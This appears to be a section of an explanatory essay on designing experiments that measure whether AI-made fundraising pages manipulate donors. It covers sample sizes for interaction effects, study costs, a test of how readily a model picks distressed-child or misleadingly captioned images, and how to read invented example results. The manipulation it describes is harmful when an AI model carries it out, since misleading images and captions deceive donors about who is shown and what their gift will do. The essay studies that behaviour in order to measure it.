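The test of whether the girl's picture weakens the response to the number of meals needs the most people, because it estimates an *interaction*, a difference between two differences. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why the sample must be so large. Let *N* be the total number of people and *σ* the standard deviation of gifts.

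The difference between the averages of two groups of *N*/2 people has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. An interaction combines four averages, each from *N*/4 people. Its variance is four times *σ*²/(*N*/4), or 16*σ*²/*N*, so its standard error is 4*σ*/√*N*, twice as large.

As with a simple difference, an 80% chance of detection requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of *d* = 0.10:

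0.10*σ* = 2.8 × 4*σ*/√*N*

√*N* = 112

*N* = 12,544

That is 3,136 people in each of the four cells (girl or courtyard, ten days of meals or two). Detecting a simple difference of the same size between two groups takes 3,136 people in total. The "16 times" in the post's title comes from assuming that an interaction is half as large as the main effect, which would require more than 50,000 people here.

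The interaction may also be smaller than 0.10. Suppose people give 0.10 standard deviations more to the better programme beside a courtyard, but only 0.03 more beside the girl. Her picture has cut their response by 70%, yet the interaction is only 0.07, and detecting it takes 25,600 people. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if a second factor cuts an effect by 70%, a study needs four times as many people per cell as the one that found the original effect.

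Psychologists often test for interactions with far too few people. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. In the blog post's example, where the chance was 10%, statistically significant estimates were on average more than three times the true effect.

One way to save money is to let each person decide about both programmes. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that designs where people differ on one factor and experience both levels of the other increased power by 75%. But seeing ten days of meals next to two would make the difference obvious, and people might respond to it far more than they would on a real fundraising page. It is probably worth paying for the extra participants needed to show each person only one programme.

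Researchers can study the label without recruiting more people. If they split each of the four cells in half and show the label to one half, they can use all 12,544 people to study both the label and the number of meals. The five other groups (no appeal, words only, professional photographs, edited photographs and the group scene) could have 1,840 people each, for a total of 21,744. At $2 for taking part and a $5 bonus, the study would cost about $152,000 before fees and follow-ups. This is a large sample, but it seems feasible because the petition study had 14,779 participants.

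### How often a model chooses such pictures

The tests described so far measure efficacy, meaning how well a model can manipulate people, so researchers need a separate test for propensity, meaning how readily it tries to. This test doesn't require participants. Researchers could give a model 1,000 different fundraising briefs, each with a fact sheet and a library of 20 photographs, and ask it to make a page for each one. They wouldn't mention emotion in the instructions. They would record which photograph the model picks, then repeat the test with a model that can generate its own images.

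The share of pages showing a distressed child is hard to interpret without a baseline. If four of the 20 photographs show one, picking at random would give 20%. If the model picks such a photograph 55% of the time and professional fundraisers given the same briefs do so 50% of the time, the model chooses them far more often than chance but about as often as professionals. That similarity doesn't establish that its choices are acceptable.

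Counting choices that mislead would be more informative. If the fact sheet says that 3% of children in the district are severely malnourished, a page whose only picture shows an emaciated child gives the wrong impression. A caption that presents an AI-generated image of a girl as a photo of a real child also misleads. An AI judge could do the initial count, and people could check a sample.

Researchers should run the same briefs two more times, once with an instruction to raise as much money as possible and once with an instruction to use emotional pictures. Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between similar instructions in text. A model that rarely misleads unprompted but always does so on request is mainly a danger when a dishonest person uses it.

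### Reading the results

The following results are invented. Gifts have a standard deviation of $2, so an effect of *d* = 0.10 is 20 cents. The AI label made no difference.

| Group | Average gift |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $1.00 |
| Words only | $1.40 |
| Neutral picture | $1.40 |
| Professional photograph | $1.65 |
| Group scene | $1.45 |
| One child | $1.70 |

The words raised 40 cents, and adding a picture of a courtyard made no difference. Adding the girl's picture raised another 30 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 37 cents. Showing one child instead of a group raised 25 cents more. The model's pictures raised five cents more than the fundraisers' pictures, but the interval runs from about −7 to 17 cents, so the result does not show that AI chooses better pictures than professionals.

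The 30 cents could be honest persuasion or manipulation. Dividing the gifts by programme helps:

| | Two days of meals | Ten days of meals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral picture | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| One child | $1.65 | $1.75 | $0.10 |

People who saw the courtyard gave 40 cents more to the better programme than to the other, while people who saw the girl gave 10 cents more. The difference between these gaps, the interaction, is −30 cents, with an interval of about −44 to −16. The picture of the girl raised most of its extra money for the programme that does less good, as one would expect if it weakened people's reasoning. If it had raised gifts by 30 cents for both programmes, this part of the test would have shown no sign of manipulation, though the picture could still have deceived people about who she was.

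Suppose that after the debriefing the average second gift is $1.10 among people who saw the courtyard and $1.15 among those who saw the girl. The gap shrank from 30 cents to five once people knew how the researchers had obtained the extra money, which strengthens the case that this was manipulation. If the gap had stayed at 30 cents, anyone calling it manipulation would have to explain why people still wanted to give the extra money after learning everything.

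A null result also has to be read with its confidence interval. Suppose the image of the girl raises an average of $1.43 and the image of the courtyard $1.40, and the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 10 cents. That rules out an effect of 20 cents, and anything close to the size of the original Rokia result. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would have run from −52 to 58 cents, and a finding of "no significant difference" would have been almost uninformative.

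Before accepting the null result, researchers should look at the other groups. If the words alone raised 40 cents more than no appeal did, the test could evidently detect persuasion, and the picture added little to the words' effect. If the words made no difference either, something probably went wrong. Participants may not have been reading, or may have decided in advance to keep the bonus.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one viewer in 50 gave $2.50 more because of the girl and nobody else reacted, the average would rise by five cents, well inside the interval. Researchers should also compare how many people in each group gave the whole $5, and check whether those people were the ones who took their money back after the debriefing.
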